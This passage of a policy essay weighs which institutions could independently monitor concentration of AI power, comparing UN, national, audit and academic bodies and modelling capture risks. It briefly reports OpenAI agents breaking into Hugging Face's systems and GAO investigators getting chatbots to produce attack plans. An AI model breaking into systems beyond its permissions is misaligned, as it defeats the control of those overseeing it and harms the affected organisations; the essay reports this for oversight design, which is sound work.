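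Regular readings make it harder to invent a danger at a convenient moment. According to the California court, the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026. If a host had published the same readings for every supplier during that time, anyone could have checked whether Anthropic's ability to alter its models had changed that winter or whether only its relations with the government had.

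## Who could run the monitor

Regular monitoring protects against invented dangers only if nobody can intimidate or buy off the people who do it. Several institutions already do parts of this work, but each has weaknesses that appear when its findings offend someone powerful.

### What a host needs

| A host needs | A simple test | What this conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Independence in appointments and budget | Can it criticise whoever appoints and pays its staff, and survive the next budget? | Legal access, which usually comes from a state the host has to watch |
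| Legal access to data | Can it demand a record that the holder wants to keep? | Publication, because access to secrets comes with secrecy rules |
| Technical skill | Can it tell whether a company's test results are sound? | Independence, because the best-qualified people often work for AI companies |
| Standing with rival governments | Would both the United States and China accept its figures as honest? | A route to action, because governments resist bodies that can act against them |
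| A duty to publish | Do its readings come out on a fixed date, even if they embarrass someone? | Access to voluntary data, which the holder can cut off |
| A route to those who can act | Does anyone with legal powers have to answer it? | Independence, because consequences give people a reason to control the host |

The conflict over legal access is the hardest to resolve. GAO, the US audit office, can inspect most federal agencies, but in 2002 it had to sue Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of an energy policy task force. A federal judge dismissed the case because the head of GAO had no standing to bring it, and GAO didn't appeal. Its right of access was therefore weakest against the part of government that a monitor would most need to inspect. A private institute has no such right, so it sees only what companies and officials choose to release.

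### Two hosts under pressure

The World Bank ended its Doing Business index in September 2021. The law firm WilmerHale, which the bank had hired to investigate irregular data, found that staff had altered figures for the 2018 edition to improve China's position. They did so under pressure from aides to the bank's president and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, who denied wrongdoing. The changes moved China from 85th place to 78th. At the time, the bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital.

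The countries in the ranking also owned the bank, so funders could put pressure on the people who compiled the data. AI companies that paid for a monitor would have similar influence. A host can make hidden changes to the data harder by publishing every input and a log of who altered it. A small change to a few inputs can also shift a position in a ranking by several places, which is another reason to prefer a dashboard.

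The second case involved open pressure. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by 258,000 in total. Hours later, President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and called the figures "rigged", without offering evidence. She had a four-year term, but the law let the president end it early. Commissioners see the monthly figures only after staff have finished them, so firing one doesn't change the numbers by itself, but the next commissioner knows that an unwelcome revision can lead to dismissal.

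Honest statistics are routinely revised. Estimates from employer surveys, for example, improve as late replies arrive. A monitor's figures on computing capacity would also need revisions. The law that sets up the monitor should fix the revision dates in advance and forbid dismissing anyone for publishing revisions.

### The UN panel and other international bodies

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest membership. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provide for 40 experts, with no more than two from the same country or employer. The secretary-general selected the proposed members from over 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.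 Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against.

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". The panel can also work fairly quickly. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it published a brief on them by the end of the same summer, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

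But the panel can only review existing research, so it can't demand a company's records. The resolution also excludes military AI, which would leave out a ruler's use of AI in the army. The panel has very little ability to prompt action, because it may not recommend policies and it presents its report to a yearly dialogue that the United Nations describes as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body.

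Its funding is uncertain too. The resolution gave it no new budget, and the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for contributions. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel names these donors without giving amounts or conditions, and doesn't publish its members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes a disclosure by The Guardian that the Omidyar Network has bought shares in Anthropic. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest.

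Publishing each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database, would be an easy improvement. Tucker and colleagues also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. They would also separate the panel from its secretariat, which the UN's technology office coordinates. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, member states had been unwilling to give that office the job. The people who help draft the panel's reports answer to the panel on content and to the UN University on administrative matters.

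American opposition is a bigger problem. A US official told the General Assembly that the country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", the Inquirer reports. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) records President Trump's decision in January to leave or stop supporting 66 bodies, including the UN University. Other governments have doubts. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* notes that Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert Russia had nominated. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in 2027, so if the members anger enough governments, the panel could lose its mandate before their terms end in 2029.

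The *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 nations commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, has similar strengths and limits. Ninety-six experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the first edition, published in January 2025. They too review published research and have no power to inspect anything. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so a warning from one group would only weakly confirm a warning from the other.

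The OECD would be better suited to maintaining common definitions than to raising alarms. It has skilled statisticians and long experience of persuading governments to measure things in the same way. Most of its 38 members are rich democracies, and China isn't a member. Its AI incidents monitor uses AI to help sort news articles. One entry, *Analysis Warns of AI Infrastructure Concentration Risks*, covers the concentration of computing capacity in a few companies. It is classed as a "hazard" because no specific harm has occurred yet, and it carries a disclaimer that the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Such entries help users find events, but they contain no measurements of their own, and their number depends on what journalists cover.

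### Institutes, auditors and regulators

The US government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

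The government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

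The move nearly disqualifies the centre from monitoring AI power concentration, because the president's own use of AI is one of the things to watch. Some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, and that may be true for its work testing whether a model can help a hacker. Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and stronger technical staff, but it belongs to a ministry and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

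Audit offices are much better protected. The head of GAO has a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. GAO's budget is less secure. In 2025, while GAO was finding that the administration had unlawfully withheld funds, a House committee proposed cutting its budget by almost half, though Congress ultimately kept it level. GAO can test AI systems. Kornbluh describes how its investigators posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. GAO could also run the drills that show how well ministries work without AI, but its access to private companies is limited.

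Competition authorities have the opposite strengths. They can demand records from companies but not from armies, and governments can replace the authorities' leaders. In January 2025 British ministers pushed out the chair of the UK authority because they wanted it to do more for economic growth, and replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business. Two months later, Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission.

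### Universities and non-profits

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, rates democracy around the world using some 4,000 experts. It aims for at least five experts to answer each question about each country, and keeps their names confidential so that experts in dictatorships can take part. This method would suit judgements such as whether officials can still refuse unlawful orders. But expert ratings can drift with the experts' mood. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of global democratic decline in more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections. A monitor should therefore show expert ratings alongside counts of events.

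The AI Power Disparity Index paper suggests that an established initiative such as Stanford's AI Index could run the index. That would give the index a known name, regular publication and people who know the data. However, the AI Index's steering committee in 2025 included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Industry members may improve the sections on technical progress, but they shouldn't help decide how to measure their own companies' power.

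Epoch AI has the best public record on computing capacity, but its dealings with OpenAI show how a funder can restrict a small institute. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing this until OpenAI announced a new model's results in December 2024. Epoch later admitted that it should have insisted on more openness. The monitor's host should refuse any contract that lets a funder decide when the public learns about the funding.

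The ratings below are rough judgements based on these mandates and records.

| Candidate | Independence | Legal access | Skill | Standing with rivals | Duty to publish | Route to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Partial | None | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| International AI Safety Report | Partial | None | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| OECD | Partial | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial |
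| CAISSI | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| UK AI Security Institute | Partial | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| GAO | Strong | Strong for agencies, weak for companies | Partial | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Competition authorities | Partial | Strong for companies, none for armies | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| V-Dem | Strong | None | Strong on democracy, weak on AI | Partial | Partial | Weak |
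| Stanford AI Index | Partial | None | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Epoch AI | Partial | None | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |

Adding up each row would be a mistake, because skill can't make up for a lack of data. No candidate has both strong legal access and strong standing abroad, and a new institution would probably face the same trade-off.

### Ways to protect independence

The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers at the Council of Europe, gives opinions on laws and constitutions. Governments appoint its members, who serve as individuals. Its reputation leads courts and the EU to use its opinions as evidence, but it can't enforce them. Poland's government asked for an opinion on changes to its constitutional court in December 2015. The commission criticised the changes in March 2016, and the government carried on. The commission also generally waits for a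 request, whereas a monitor must be able to act without one. The United States is leaving the commission under a decision of January 2026.

Fiscal councils, which check governments' budget plans, are a closer model. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has a legal right to government information, and a parliamentary committee can veto the appointment or dismissal of its leaders. In September 2022 ministers announced large tax cuts without asking it for a forecast, and the government's borrowing costs jumped. A 2024 law now lets the office assess major plans even when ministers don't ask, and a monitor of AI power concentration needs the same right.

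In Hungary, a council founded in 2009 criticised the new government's budget plans in 2010. In response, parliament cut nearly all the council's funding and replaced it with a body that had no comparable team of analysts. Kornbluh wants an American AI agency to have its own source of funds, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does, but this works only if payment is automatic. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, declined to request its next payment from the Federal Reserve.

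A president who fills one seat a year on a seven-member board will have appointed a majority within four years. On a nine-member board with staggered nine-year terms, a president fills only four seats in one term but eight in two. The law should therefore let several institutions choose members, with the president naming no more than three of the nine.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system, has a useful way to prompt action. It can issue warnings and recommendations, and authorities that receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why not. In 2016 it publicly warned eight countries about their housing markets. Three years later it judged that six of them still had serious weaknesses and sent them recommendations. That pace would be slow for monitoring a fast-moving AI developer. Central banks also hold most of the board's votes, and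 making a warning public takes a two-thirds majority, so people who might receive a warning help decide whether to publish it. To avoid this conflict of interest, an AI monitor shouldn't draw its judges from the bodies they assess.

Governments have even more say in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve the summary of each scientific report line by line. Scientists can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, but governments can still leave things out. In 2014 they removed figures showing emissions by countries' income group from one summary, although the data stayed in the full report. The benefit of this method is that governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved. It is wrong for a monitor's findings, because no ruler would approve a finding that their own power is growing. It could work for the definitions and thresholds,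 which governments would approve before they knew whom the monitor would flag.

### One host, several, or a division of labour

A central host could combine evidence from different sources, and the danger may be visible only when someone does. A company's lead in research and a ministry's dependence on that company may each look tolerable but together justify an alarm. A single host can make that connection within days. Companies also report only once, fewer people handle secrets, and it is clear who is responsible for a missed warning. But anyone who captures the host controls all of the monitor's readings.

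Argentina shows why several competing monitors can be safer than one. In 2007 its government took control of the office that measured inflation. Official inflation then stayed near 10% for years, while private estimates were above 20%. When the government fined consultants for publishing their own figures, opposition members of Congress, who had immunity, published an average of those figures. Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who were beyond the government's reach, collected prices from shops' websites.

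Unlike prices, however, records of who can alter a military AI system aren't public. Several monitors may also depend on the same source. Stanford, for example, takes its list of notable models from Epoch. And politicians can pick the monitor they like. If five monitors each raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases, at least one will do so in about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). Requiring three of the five to agree cuts this to about 0.1%. If each monitor catches 80% of real dangers, at least three will catch the same danger 94% of the time. These combined figures assume that the monitors make their mistakes independently.

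Three bodies could divide the work, with one measuring, another judging whether the readings call for an alarm, and a third acting. The United States handles recessions partly this way. Government offices produce the statistics, a committee of academic economists at a private institute decides when a recession began, and Congress and the Federal Reserve respond as they see fit. The committee doesn't control the money that might be released in a recession, so it has little reason to declare one falsely. But it is slow. It took a year to announce the recession that began in December 2007, so a judging body for AI would need a deadline.

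Events in June 2026 strengthen the case for separation. Tucker and colleagues recount that the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISSI, used an export-control order to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide. Officials imposed and lifted the 18-day suspension at their discretion. Even if they had good reasons, outsiders had no separate finding to check those reasons against.

To compare the arrangements, suppose each body independently has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to hide a real danger or invent a false one.

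| Arrangement | A real danger gets no response | An invented danger gets a response |
|---|---|---|
| One central host | 10% | 10% |
| Three monitors, any of which can trigger a response | 0.1% | 27% |
| One body measures, one judges, one acts | 27% | 0.1% |
| Three bodies measure, one judges, one acts | 19% | 0.3% |

Assigning measuring, judging and acting to one body each makes it very hard to use the monitor as a pretext, but it also lets a single captured body block a real warning. Having several bodies measure reduces this risk a little. Most of the remaining 19% risk comes from the judging and acting bodies, so an audit or a freeze on new contracts should begin automatically if either misses its deadline. Every figure in the table would be too optimistic if a president put pressure on all the bodies at once.

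The last arrangement, with such deadlines, is the best of the four. In the United States, GAO could measure the government's dependence on AI, a state authority could collect developers' reports, and a university could publish estimates from public data. A nine-member panel with mixed appointments would judge the readings, and Congress, regulators and the courts would act. The OECD or the UN panel could maintain the definitions so that readings can be compared across countries.

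Much of this needs new laws, and the people whose power the monitor would check may block them. Epoch AI, Stanford and V-Dem could still start a joint dashboard with the data they have. It would have no legal right to obtain more data and no formal way to trigger action, but it wouldn't need any government's approval, and an official host that took over later would inherit several years of readings.
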